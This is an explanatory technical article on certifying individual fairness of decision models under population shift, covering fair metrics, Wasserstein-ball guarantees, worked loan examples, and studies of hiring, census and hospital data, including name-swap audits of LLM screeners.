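# Distributionally robust individual fairness: certifying similar treatment when the population shifts

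## Similar people, similar treatment, and why a test on one sample is not enough

Distributionally robust individual fairness is a requirement on models that help make decisions about people, such as whom to interview, whom to lend to, or which patients to watch closely after an operation. It combines two older ideas. Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs for people who are similar with respect to the task. Distributional robustness requires a property to hold for the measured population and for a range of populations near it. A developer who can prove that a model is individually fair across such a range can offer some guarantee about how it will treat people who have not applied yet.

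Here, a model is a function that takes a list of features, such as income, years of schooling and ZIP code, and returns a score or a yes or no. Some features are protected attributes, such as race or sex, on which the decision should not depend. Deleting them does not help much, because other features, called proxies, often carry the same information. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", too permissive because ZIP codes can correlate strongly with ethnicity.

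A developer observes only a sample of n people, not the whole population. Every measurement on that sample describes the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n people weight 1/n and everyone else weight zero. Distribution shift is the difference between the population the sample came from and the people the model is later used on, who may live in another state or apply in another year.

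### The condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave individual fairness its standard mathematical form. They start from a fair metric, a distance d(x, x′) between two people that is small when the two deserve the same treatment in the task at hand. Such people can differ a good deal in other ways. A young, obese person and an old, fit one may be similar as far as the risk of stroke goes, to take an example from *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026). Writing h(x) for the model's output, the condition is

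distance between h(x) and h(x′) ≤ L · d(x, x′), for every pair x, x′.

The constant L limits how fast outputs may change as people grow less alike. With L = 2, two applicants at distance 0.05 may receive scores that differ by at most 0.1. The 2011 paper has no L, because rescaling the metric has the same effect; later papers added it. In the 2011 paper, outputs are probabilities, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of a cut-off get nearly identical chances instead of a yes and a no. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public, and imagined a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. A model that gives everybody the same output trivially satisfies the condition, so the condition is only useful alongside an accuracy requirement.

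Group fairness, the rival tradition, compares averages. Its simplest criterion, demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the example of a model that approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, a gap of 0.4. Group criteria are popular largely because they need no metric and an analyst can estimate them directly from a sample. But an employer can satisfy them in bad faith. Dwork and colleagues describe one who matches the rates by deliberately selecting unqualified members of a minority over qualified ones, so as to have a record of failures to point to later. Individual fairness rules this out, but it does not imply parity, because two groups that differ in features the metric treats as relevant may also differ in their average outcomes.

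### A test of similar treatment

The best-known test of this kind predates the definition. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. For most advertisements they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés, and in each pair they randomly gave one a distinctively African-American name and the other a distinctively White name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and surveyed people on the street to check that they associated each name with the intended race.

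Employers responded with a callback to 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with African-American names. That is about one callback for every ten applications with a White name and one for every fifteen with an African-American name. The difference was as large as the gain from eight more years of work experience. The researchers note that the experiment measured callbacks, not job offers, and that it varied names, which some employers may not have noticed or read as a sign of race.

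A fair metric for hiring should put two résumés that differ only in the name at distance zero, or close to it. Under the definition, any difference in output is then a violation. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, interpret the experiment as swapping the name on each résumé and counting how often the decision changes. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured something slightly different, the callback gap, which is a difference between two averages, so decisions that flip in opposite directions cancel out.

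When a language model does the screening, researchers can show it both versions of an application and count how often its answer changes, which can be far more often than the average gap between groups suggests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of profiles each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, but its answer changed with the name in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). Llama-3.1-8B leaned the other way by 3.01 points and changed its answer in 3,643 pairs (about 15%). GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap, yet it and every other tested model released since 2024 gave different answers in at least 547 pairs, roughly one in 44. Some of these changes probably reflect sensitivity to the names themselves rather than to race, but they still violate similar treatment, and comparing averages hides most of them.

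The form of the test also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction. Asking the model to rank applicants rather than rate them made about as much difference as the demographic cue.

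### One person, every possible person, and the populations in between

A name swap tests one change per person, whereas the definitions now in use cover all small changes at once. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023) gives a local form and a global one. The local form compares one person, x, with everyone, real or imaginary, whose fair-metric distance from x is at most a similarity radius, delta (δ). The violation at x is the largest difference between the model's output for x and its output for any of these people, and the model is locally fair at x if the violation is at most a stated epsilon (ε). The global form requires this to hold, with the same ε, at every possible input. A model that meets the condition of Dwork and colleagues with constant L is globally fair at every radius, with ε = Lδ.

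If everyone in a sample passes the local check, the auditor has learned only about those n people and their near neighbours. Suppose a lender's sampled applicants all earn between $30,000 and $80,000, but its model weighs postcode heavily only for incomes above $100,000. No sampled applicant has a near neighbour in that range, so the check finds no problem. In *Training Individually Fair ML Models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) point out that, for audits in general, a search that may move people away from their recorded features can reveal disparate treatment "not visible in the audit data alone".

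An auditor can learn about tomorrow's applicants from a sample if both come from the same population. The average violation in a fresh sample is then likely to be close to the average among those applicants. For violations between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sampling error) puts the two averages within 0.05 of each other with 95% probability once the sample holds about 740 people who were not in the model's training data. If tomorrow's applicants come from a different population, the inequality gives no such guarantee, however large the sample.

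The global form removes that dependence, because a model that is fair at every possible input is fair in every population. But Wicker and colleagues point out that a global guarantee for small-business loans must cover a three-year-old billionaire. A developer then works to protect people who do not exist, and the model may lose accuracy as a result. Limits on each feature separately would exclude the three-year-old but still allow a twenty-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Covering the whole input space also takes too much computation for all but very small networks.

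A lender or regulator wants something between these. The people to protect are those who might plausibly apply, and they will probably resemble the people in the sample without matching them. The distributional requirement is therefore that the average violation stay below ε in every population within a stated distance, the shift radius gamma (γ), of the observed one. A nearby population may contain somewhat older or poorer applicants, but it can contain few infant billionaires, because turning many ordinary applicants into them would use up all of γ. The requirement limits only the average, so a low ε can coexist with a large violation for a few people.

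### Does fairness carry over?

This matters because a model that is fair in one population is not reliably fair in the next. Taturyan and colleagues criticize researchers in both traditions for evaluating fairness against one fixed distribution. In theory, that criticism does not apply to the global condition, but it does apply to most of the checks that are practical to run.

The main evidence comes from US census records. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced Folktables, a collection of datasets built to replace a widely used one from 1994. It draws on the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year, and defines five prediction tasks, including whether a person earns more than $50,000, has a job or has public health insurance. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes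 32,385 possible pairs of populations (*ShapShift*, 2026).

Ding and colleagues trained income models (ensembles of decision trees) on one state and tested them on the other 49. Both accuracy and the racial gap in favourable predictions varied substantially from state to state, and could move in either direction. An adjustment that removed the gap in the training state often failed to remove it elsewhere. The adjustment also lowered accuracy, by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others.

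The same study found nearly the opposite over time. A model that Ding and colleagues trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate by 2018, but its racial gap stayed essentially constant, with or without a correction. They call this somewhat surprising and do not explain it.

A longer medical study is less reassuring. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients, although it did not use race as a feature. The racial gap in calibration, the match between predicted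 and actual risk, mostly stayed stable. The two studies cover different subjects and periods, but much of their disagreement may come from their different measures. Demographic parity depends only on the predictions, whereas an accuracy gap can also change when the outcomes do.

Theory gives a reason to expect such mixed results. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) analyses the case in which only the frequency of the outcome within each group changes. An unchanged model then keeps the same error rates within each group, but other fairness criteria can change. One sample can also mislead even when the population has not shifted. In an experiment in *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), the researchers drew 1,000 people from a credit dataset 10,000 times, trained a classifier on each draw and compared its apparent fairness with its fairness on the full data. The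 measured values varied widely between draws.

These findings concern group fairness and bear on individual fairness only by analogy. There is less direct evidence. Wicker and colleagues trained networks on Folktables to be fair around the sampled individuals, then computed a proven upper bound on the average violation, both in the original population and in the worst of several real shifts of place or time. The bound rose from 0.040 to 0.090 for employment, from 0.162 to 0.253 for health insurance, and from 0.076 to 0.092 for income. Some of the rise may come from looser bounds, and the worst of several populations will tend to look worse than the original by chance alone. Still, a developer who quoted the original bound for employment would have reported less than half the bound for the worst shift.

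### Why not audit again?

For many uses, auditing again when the population changes is a sensible alternative to guarantees about hypothetical populations. A repeat audit deals with the shift that actually happened, needs no guess about γ, and will detect a change far larger than any certificate allowed for.

However, it has to wait for data, which can take a long time, and meanwhile the model stays in use and its decisions stand. The veterans' records include 145,559 operations on women over the 39 quarters of follow-up, or about 3,700 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, fewer than 40 women would die in a typical quarter, too few to measure precisely a modest change in how well the mortality model works for women. Davis and colleagues found the numbers too small to analyse at all for patients who were neither Black nor White.

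Davis and colleagues also tested automatic updating, which recalibrated a model whenever its overall calibration slipped, but this did not always restore fairness. For readmission, it returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to roughly its original size. For pneumonia, four updates improved accuracy for Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had emerged between them. It is still unclear when a hospital should pause a tool whose fairness has drifted, and *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists this among the questions for researchers and policymakers to resolve.

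An auditor can check individual fairness without waiting for deaths or defaults, because a violation depends on the model and people's features, not on what later happens to them. Wicker and colleagues suggest that their local check is fast enough to run at the moment of decision. A lender could then test each applicant and send doubtful cases to a human. That would catch violations before they did harm, provided there were few enough doubtful cases for the staff to handle. The number of doubtful cases depends on who applies, and a lender choosing a model, or a regulator approving one, has to estimate it before anyone applies.

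## Deciding who counts as similar

Someone has to decide which applicants are similar before a lender can estimate how many a model would treat unfairly. This definition of similarity, called the fair metric, must be chosen before a model can be certified. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, call the lack of accepted metrics the main barrier to wider use of individual fairness. Researchers have tried several ways to address this, and the choice between them can greatly change the estimate.

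### A metric for two features

Suppose a lender knows two things about each applicant: an income score and a neighbourhood index that rates the applicant's postcode. Both run from 0 to 1. Income bears directly on whether someone can repay. The index may bear on it a little, through property values for instance, but it also tracks race. The lender therefore adopts the metric

d² = (income difference)² + 0.01 × (index difference)².

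At a similarity radius δ of 0.05, two applicants with the same index are similar if their income scores differ by at most 0.05. Two applicants with the same income are similar if their indices differ by at most 0.5, because 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05². The larger the difference in one feature, the smaller the difference allowed in the other. For example, applicants whose indices differ by 0.4 can differ by at most 0.03 in income. The people similar to a given applicant therefore fill an ellipse, which Wicker and colleagues enclose in a box to make bounds easier to compute.

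This is a simple case of a Mahalanobis distance, which has the form d² = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ (x − x′). The matrix Σ holds the weights, which here are 1 and 0.01 on the diagonal. Off-diagonal entries would let the metric weight combinations of features. Most methods for obtaining a fair metric are ways of choosing Σ.

### Naming the directions to ignore

An expert can write the weights down, as the lender did. This requires no records of anyone's race, and a regulator can read the weights and dispute them. Writing them by hand becomes impractical when a model takes hundreds of features that mean nothing individually. In that case, the expert can list examples whose differences should not affect the model's output and compute the sensitive directions from them.

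Yurochkin and colleagues tested two similarity metrics on a network that rates words as positive or negative and represents each word by 300 numbers. After ordinary training, the network rated typically White names more favourably than typically African-American ones. The first metric treated 94 names as equivalent and ignored every direction in which they differ. The second ignored the 50 main directions of variation among about 11,000 baby names from New York City. Retraining with the first metric cut the racial gap in the network's raw scores from 7.01 to 0.11, and retraining with the second cut it to 0.30. But the 94 names used to build the first metric were also the test set. The baby-name metric did better when the researchers compared sentences about Italian and Mexican food, which involved no names. It cut that gap from 4.10 to 0.23, while the metric based on the 94 hand-picked names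 cut it to 1.11. They call this "fairness over-fitting" and warn against expert knowledge that is too specific.

If some records include the protected attribute, the developer can use them to find the sensitive directions. For example, the developer can fit a logistic regression that predicts race from the other features and take its coefficients as a direction. To compare two people, the developer subtracts one person's features from the other's, removes the part of the difference that lies along that direction, and measures what remains. Only a small part of the data has to record race, and the developer no longer needs those labels once the metric exists, which helps where privacy rules restrict their use.

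Yurochkin and colleagues applied a version of this to census data, using a metric that ignored differences in recorded gender and race, as well as differences along the coefficient vector of a regression predicting gender. They then swapped "husband" and "wife" in each person's record. A network trained with the metric predicted the same income for both versions of the record for 93.4% of people, compared with 84.8% for an ordinary network. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%.

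The method's weakness is that it discards whatever predicts race, relevant or not. Suppose the lender's regression gives income a coefficient of 1 and the index a coefficient of 2. The method then assigns distance zero between an applicant with income 0.4 and index 0.3 and another with income 0.6 and index 0.7, because the differences, 0.2 and 0.4, lie exactly along the ignored direction. Most lenders would say the income gap matters. The method also uses only the direction of the coefficients, not their size, so a regression that barely predicts race removes as much as an accurate one.

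### Asking people who is comparable

People may find it easier to judge cases than to set weights. Mukherjee and colleagues offer two methods, each for a different kind of judgement.

The first, FACE, starts from groups whose members somebody considers comparable, such as a list of first names. It models a person's features as the sum of a sensitive part, a relevant part and noise. The relevant part hardly varies within a good group, so FACE treats the directions in which members differ most as sensitive, and its metric ignores them. If the group is less uniform than assumed, the metric will be wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues bound this error by 1/(r − 1), where r compares the variation along the sensitive directions with the variation from everything else. The bound is 0.1 when r = 11 and 0.5 when r = 3, where an error of 1 means that the metric ignores a direction it should count in full.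 Adding more people of the same kind does not reduce this part of the error.

The second method, EXPLORE, uses yes-or-no answers about pairs. It assumes that a judge calls two people comparable with probability 2/(1 + e^(d²)), which is 1 at distance zero, about 54% at distance 1 and under 4% at distance 2. It then finds the Σ that makes the observed answers most likely. EXPLORE gets less information from each large group than FACE does, but it is less affected by inconsistent judgements.

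On a standard test of word associations, each method removed five of seven racial, gender and age biases and kept harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasantness. The census experiment is weaker evidence for learning a metric from people's judgments, because nobody judged the pairs. Instead, the researchers labelled two people comparable if they were of opposite gender and on the same side of $50,000 in income. If employers underpaid some of the women, the resulting metric treats the underpayment as a relevant difference.

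A third kind of question is relative, such as whether applicant A is more like B or C. Suppose B matches A except for an income score 0.05 higher, and C matches A except for an index 0.5 higher. Under the loan metric, B and C are equally far from A. A loan officer who regularly answers "B" thinks the index deserves a weight above 0.01. Wang, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, note that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones, but that absolute ratings may be easier to obtain because institutions already hold them.

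Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a metric from answers about whether B or C is closer to A, even when some answers are mistaken. They assume that mistakes are more likely when B and C are almost equally far from A. They trained classifiers with the estimated metric and measured unfairness under both that metric and the true one. On five datasets the two measurements differed by less than 1%. However, the "true" metric was a random matrix, and a computer simulated the answers. For the synthetic datasets of 120 people, it generated some 840,000 answers, covering about half of all possible questions. No panel of loan officers will supply that many, and the experiment does not show how well the method works with a few hundred.

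Relative answers also leave the lender to decide which pairs are similar enough to protect and how large a score gap to accept. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) treats these as separate choices. Some methods skip the metric and impose the judged pairs directly as constraints on the model. That can work for a fixed set of people, but a guarantee about future applicants needs a rule for pairs that nobody has judged.

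### Using a causal model

A protected attribute may influence the very features on which a metric compares people. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, show what can then go wrong, using gender (G, with 1 for a man and 0 for a woman), education (E) and income (I). A structural causal model expresses each feature as a function of its causes plus a background term U, which stands for whatever is particular to the person. They compare two such models:

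- Model 1: E = U_E and I = U_I
- Model 2: E = G + U_E and I = G + 2E + U_I

Suppose a man has education 1 and income 1, in units where negative values are possible. His counterfactual twin is the woman with the same background terms. In model 1, gender affects no other variable, so she also has education 1 and income 1. If distance is the difference in education plus the difference in income, the distance between the twins is 0.

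In model 2, the man's background terms are U_E = 1 − 1 = 0 and U_I = 1 − 1 − 2 = −2. Setting G to 0 gives his twin an education of 0 and an income of 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. The distance between them is now 1 + 3 = 4, although they differ only in gender and its consequences.

The two models also give different distances for small changes. If the man's education rises by 0.05, he moves 0.05 in model 1 but 0.15 in model 2, where his income also rises by 0.1. With a radius of 0.1, he would not count as similar to himself with slightly more schooling in model 2.

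Ehyaei and colleagues therefore define a causally fair dissimilarity function, which must assign counterfactual twins a distance of zero and keep distances small when a non-sensitive feature changes slightly. To build one, they work back from people's features to their background terms, drop the sensitive attributes, and measure distance on the rest. In model 2, that means comparing people on E − G and on I − G − 2E. The twins are then at distance 0, and the man with slightly more education is 0.05 from where he started. Because different people can now be at distance zero, the usual duality theorems do not all apply, so they prove a new one.

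The regression method produces a different metric. With enough data from model 2, a regression that predicts gender from education and income converges to income minus education, the combination that best predicts gender. The metric ignores differences along that direction. But the twins differ by 1 in education and 3 in income, and most of that difference lies outside the ignored direction, so their straight-line distance falls only from about 3.2 to 2.8. A developer who wants twins treated alike needs to know what gender changes, not just how to predict gender.

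That knowledge is hard to get. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the background terms add to the effects of the causes and that no hidden factor influences several features at once. They admit that the first assumption will not fit all real cases. Even a correct causal model doesn't settle who should count as similar. In model 2, a woman with income −2 counts as the equal of a man with income 1. That might be right for a scholarship, but a lender could object that people repay loans out of the income they actually have.

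### What a wrong metric costs

If the model's score in the loan example rises by 0.4 as the index goes from 0 to 1, the violation for an applicant at index 0 is 0.2, because the loan metric counts people up to index 0.5 as similar. If the right weight on the index were 0.0025 instead of 0.01, everyone on the index would count as similar to this applicant, and the violation would be 0.4. If the right weight were 0.04, the violation would be 0.1, and a developer who trained the model to satisfy the stricter metric, with weight 0.01, might have sacrificed accuracy unnecessarily.

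Yurochkin and colleagues analyse the same problem for whole populations. They compare two quantities: the worst average loss that an auditor computes from a sample with a learned metric, and the true worst average loss under the correct metric. Their bound on the difference has several terms that shrink as the sample size n grows, and one that does not:

L × κ / √γ

Squared fair distance measures how far a person is moved, κ is the largest error in that measure for any move, L is the most the loss can change per unit of fair distance, and γ is the shift radius. The proof uses a multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of movement, which is at most L/√γ. Multiplying the error κ by this limit gives the term Lκ/√γ. This term grows as γ shrinks, so the bound is weaker for small shifts.

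Suppose every sampled applicant is at index 0, the lender treats the score itself as the loss, and γ is 0.0025, enough to move everyone a fair distance of 0.05. If the correct weight is 0.0025 and the lender uses 0.01, the computed worst average is 0.2 and the true one is 0.4. With L = 4 and κ = 0.0075, the formula bounds the discrepancy at 0.6, well above the actual 0.2, and Yurochkin and colleagues call the bound crude. But the certificate still understates the worst average by half, and a larger sample of applicants would not help unless it also improved the metric.

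Mukherjee and colleagues show that, for metrics learned with FACE, the error from badly chosen groups contributes directly to κ. Ehyaei and colleagues derive a comparable term for causal metrics, and this term shrinks only as fast as the estimated distance improves. Nobody yet has a general way to measure κ for a real metric, because that would require the correct metric.

The error may also be deliberate. A lender who wanted to make certification easier could set the weight on the index to 25. Applicants would then count as similar only if their indices were within 0.01 of each other, and the violation would fall from 0.2 to 0.004 without any change to the model. A certificate is therefore worth little unless its metric is published. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* proves that such manipulation is possible for models that predict scores, and argues that individual fairness is very weak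 under some choices of features and metric.

### Is similar treatment fair?

Calling a metric "correct" assumes that there is a fact about who is similar. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) accepts that fairness often requires similar treatment, but denies that similar treatment defines fairness and doubts that a correct metric always exists.

A system can treat people similarly and still treat them badly. Fleisher imagines a college that rejects every applicant, and a court system that raises every defendant's risk score by the same amount for no reason. Neither violates similar treatment, yet the people affected can rightly complain. One could reply that these cases are unjust rather than unfair, but Fleisher answers that the two are hard to separate, and that defending the definition this way would make it less useful for making machine learning ethical. The accuracy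 requirement that has to accompany individual fairness deals with much of the problem, but it does not show that the outcomes used to measure accuracy were fair.

Fleisher's main argument is that a metric depends on moral judgements made beforehand. One university's model favours White applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university's model adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each model can satisfy the mathematical condition under some metric that takes race into account. Anyone who calls the first model unfair and the second fair, or at least fairer, must already have decided which uses of race are acceptable. A measure of some other kind of similarity cannot replace a metric based on these judgements. Dwork and colleagues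 had suggested borrowing a measure from a system for diagnosing heart patients, but Fleisher objects that such a measure is unlikely to contain the necessary judgements about fairness.

Defenders can concede this and still find the metric useful. It collects judgements about particular cases and applies them consistently to thousands of others, a role that Fleisher calls promising. It also makes those judgements easier to challenge. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue that any failure of individual fairness should be demonstrable with finite evidence, and with a published metric, two applicants and their scores are enough to show a failure. This seems a good answer for anyone issuing a certificate, because they need a stated standard more than a definition of fairness.

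The objection does affect the choice of metric. Fleisher criticises the approach of Yurochkin and colleagues because it requires the same result when only a protected attribute changes, which rules out affirmative action. A causal metric can allow affirmative action. If disadvantage lowers a Black applicant's SAT score by 150 points, a Black applicant with 1250 and a White applicant with 1400 may be counterfactual twins, and the metric requires treating them equally. Fleisher uses the same two scores as an example of applicants whom an affirmative-action metric should place close together.

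A metric learned from people can also inherit their biases. Averaging many answers removes random mistakes, but not a prejudice that most of the judges share. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people mostly agree about what is fair, but that agreement may include a shared bias. Fleisher recommends checking group criteria as well, since a disparity between groups may reveal a bias in the metric. Such a disparity is a reason to examine the metric, but it does not prove bias, since the groups may differ in relevant ways.

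Finally, Fleisher argues that for some decisions no metric can exist. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions and has the same grades and SAT score. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, and the committee reasonably remains undecided. If indecision means that both applicants are equally far from an ideal applicant, Alice, then Claire's distance from Alice has not changed, because it equals Bridget's both before and after the retake. But the higher score makes Claire a better applicant, so she must now be closer to Alice, which is a contradiction.

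Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking, which would leave some pairs unranked, but notes that such a ranking would constrain treatment less and could not express how large a difference is. A defender of metrics can also question whether indecision implies equal distance. The similarity radius requires only that all three applicants be close enough to Alice to deserve similar chances, so their distances from her could be 0.30, 0.31 and 0.305 without contradiction. The college would still have to put a number on the difference between charity work and a science prize.

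## Choosing what exactly to guarantee

Once a lender has a fair metric, it still has to decide what to promise about its model. Researchers have proposed three guarantees that combine individual fairness with changes to a population, and a model can satisfy one without satisfying another. Yurochkin and colleagues called their guarantee "distributionally robust fairness". Yurochkin and Sun called a different one "distributional individual fairness", and Wicker and colleagues later used that same name for a third. Because these names are easy to confuse, this section calls them the loss guarantee, the counterpart guarantee and the shift guarantee, in that order.

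### Three definitions

All three involve moving people, which here means changing their features on paper. The Wasserstein distance between two populations is the lowest average cost of changing the people in one until they match the other, where the cost for each person depends on how far they move. For example, if half of a lender's applicants gain 0.1 in income score, the rest stay the same, and the cost is the change in income score, then the new population is 0.05 from the old one. A Wasserstein ball contains all the populations within distance γ of the sample.

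**The loss guarantee** (Yurochkin and colleagues) is

average loss in P ≤ ε, for every population P within γ of the sample.

Loss measures the model's error, for example as the difference between an applicant's score and the outcome, which is 1 for someone who repays and 0 for someone who defaults. The transport cost of a move is the squared fair distance, so a γ of 0.0025 is enough to move everyone by 0.05. Outcomes stay fixed because changing one has infinite transport cost. In this guarantee, ε limits the model's error, not the difference between two people's scores.

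**The counterpart guarantee** (Yurochkin and Sun) is

average of |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ ε, for every way of giving each applicant x a counterpart x′ such that the average of d(x, x′) is at most δ.

The applicants' features stay fixed and only their counterparts vary. An applicant can have several counterparts, each with some probability, and none of this depends on outcomes.

**The shift guarantee** (Wicker and colleagues) is

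average of v(x) in P ≤ ε, for every population P within γ of the sample,

where v(x) is the local violation at x for similarity radius δ. This guarantee uses two separate distances. The fair metric and δ determine who is comparable. The shift radius γ limits how far the population can move, and Wicker and colleagues measure that movement with an ordinary distance, which gives protected and unprotected features the same weight. If γ is zero, only the average local violation in the sample remains.

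### Two uses of the same ball

The loss guarantee and the shift guarantee both use a Wasserstein ball, but for different purposes. Yurochkin and colleagues describe γ as a limit on an auditor's search for comparable people for whom the model performs worse. Wicker and colleagues use the ball to represent populations the model might later be used on. They search separately for comparable people around each member of those populations.

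The loan metric from the previous section gives the neighbourhood index a weight of 0.01. Raising everyone's index by 0.5 therefore gives a squared fair distance of 0.0025, while raising everyone's income score by 0.5 gives 0.25. With γ at 0.0025, the loss guarantee covers a population that has moved halfway across the index, but not one in which everyone's income score has risen by 0.06. This weighting makes sense in a search for unfair treatment, but it poorly describes how applicants change from year to year, since incomes may change at least as easily as neighbourhoods.

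The loss guarantee also cannot cover a recession in which more people default, however large γ is. Changing an outcome has infinite cost, so every population in the ball has the same repayment rate as the sample.

Yurochkin and Sun prove that, under standard conditions, the worst average in a large sample is close to the worst average in the population it came from. The counterpart guarantee can therefore extend to new applicants from the same population, but it does not model a changed population, so it does not extend to applicants from another state. Wicker and colleagues considered that case when they trained models only on Californian data and bounded their unfairness elsewhere.

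Small changes in wording can also change what a guarantee covers. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) restates the counterpart guarantee with the extra condition that the counterparts, taken together, must have the same distribution as the applicants. In the earlier example, the applicants are at index 0 and the score depends only on the index, rising by 0.4 across it. With δ at 0.05, the original definition allows counterparts at index 0.5 and gives an average difference of 0.2. Under the restated definition, every counterpart must also be at index 0, so the average difference is zero and the guarantee does not detect the postcode effect. The survey also describes the shift guarantee as a bound on the probability that a randomly drawn neighbour violates fairness, whereas Wicker and colleagues bound the average size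 of the violation, using each person's worst neighbour.

### Constant and inaccurate models

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have an income score of 0.9 and repay, while the other half have an income score of 0.1 and default. All applicants have the same index. The lender is considering three models. The first uses the income score as its score, the second gives everyone 0.5, and the third ranks applicants backwards by using 1 minus the income score. The results below use δ = 0.05 and, for the loss guarantee, γ = 0.0025.

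| Model | Ordinary loss | Worst loss (loss guarantee) | Worst average difference (counterpart guarantee) | Worst average violation (shift guarantee, any γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score = income | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Everyone gets 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Score = 1 − income | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The backwards model favours people who default over people who repay, yet it does as well as the accurate model on the counterpart and shift guarantees. The constant model does better than either. Only the loss guarantee distinguishes the accurate model from the backwards one. If the lender requires a worst loss of at most 0.2, only the accurate model passes.

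Yurochkin and Sun see this separation of fairness from accuracy as an advantage because it lets a developer adjust the balance between the two directly. Yurochkin and colleagues had argued that trying to train an individually fair model is pointless if all the available ones perform poorly. Both positions are reasonable, but a counterpart or shift guarantee still needs a separate accuracy requirement, as the original definition does.

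Another version of the loss guarantee drops the accuracy requirement by subtracting the ordinary loss from the worst loss. Yurochkin and colleagues propose this gap as a certificate of fairness. In *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) use it to define distributionally robust fairness, so that name also covers two conditions. The gaps for the three models are 0.05, 0 and 0.05, and the backwards model again has the same gap as the accurate one.

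In their own audit, Maity and colleagues move each person towards comparable people for whom the loss is higher, divide the new loss by the old one, and call a model unfair if the average ratio is above a threshold. They suggest 1.25, by analogy with the four-fifths rule in US employment law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the search moves everyone in the example by 0.05, the ratio is 1.5 for the accurate model and about 1.06 for the backwards one. The accurate model therefore fails while the backwards one passes, because the same increase in loss is proportionally larger when the original loss is small. Maity and colleagues warn that small losses make the ratio noisy, but unlimited data would not fix the problem here. The example does put the accurate model at a disadvantage by counting any use of income against it. A search that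 moved people only along the index would give all three models a ratio of 1.

A search for higher losses can also miss unequal treatment. Suppose an applicant who goes on to repay has a score of 0.5, while comparable people in wealthier postcodes get 0.9. Moving the applicant to one of those postcodes would lower the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so the search won't make that move. The gap and the ratio therefore show nothing wrong for this applicant, even though the model treats them badly and the local violation is 0.4.

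Some evidence suggests that the choice between losses and outputs matters in practice. Yurochkin and Sun trained networks to detect toxic comments, then replaced words such as "gay" or "straight" in each test comment with 50 alternatives. After ordinary training, the networks gave the same verdict on all 50 versions for 62.1% of comments, compared with 72.9% after training based on the loss guarantee and 77.3% after training based on the counterpart guarantee. Each of the last two figures has a reported uncertainty of more than four points, so the difference between them is only suggestive. The two methods were almost level, at 97.6% and 97.7%, when the task was predicting people's occupations from short biographies.

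### When incomes rise

Now suppose every applicant has an income score of 0.5 and an index of 0. The model gives 0.5 to everyone with an income score below 0.8, and 0.5 plus 0.4 times the index to everyone else. The following year, everyone's income score rises by 0.3, to 0.8, and the index stays the same.

This year the local violation is zero for every applicant, since nobody within fair distance 0.05 has an income score of 0.8. Next year it will be 0.2 for every applicant, because someone with the same income and an index of 0.5 would score 0.7 instead of 0.5. A shift guarantee with γ = 0.3 covers next year's population, so even before the new applicants arrive, a lender cannot truthfully certify an ε below 0.2.

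The counterpart guarantee gives 0.063 this year and will give 0.2 if the lender repeats the calculation next year. Both numbers are correct for the applicants they describe, but a lender who relied on the first would underestimate next year's unfairness by two thirds.

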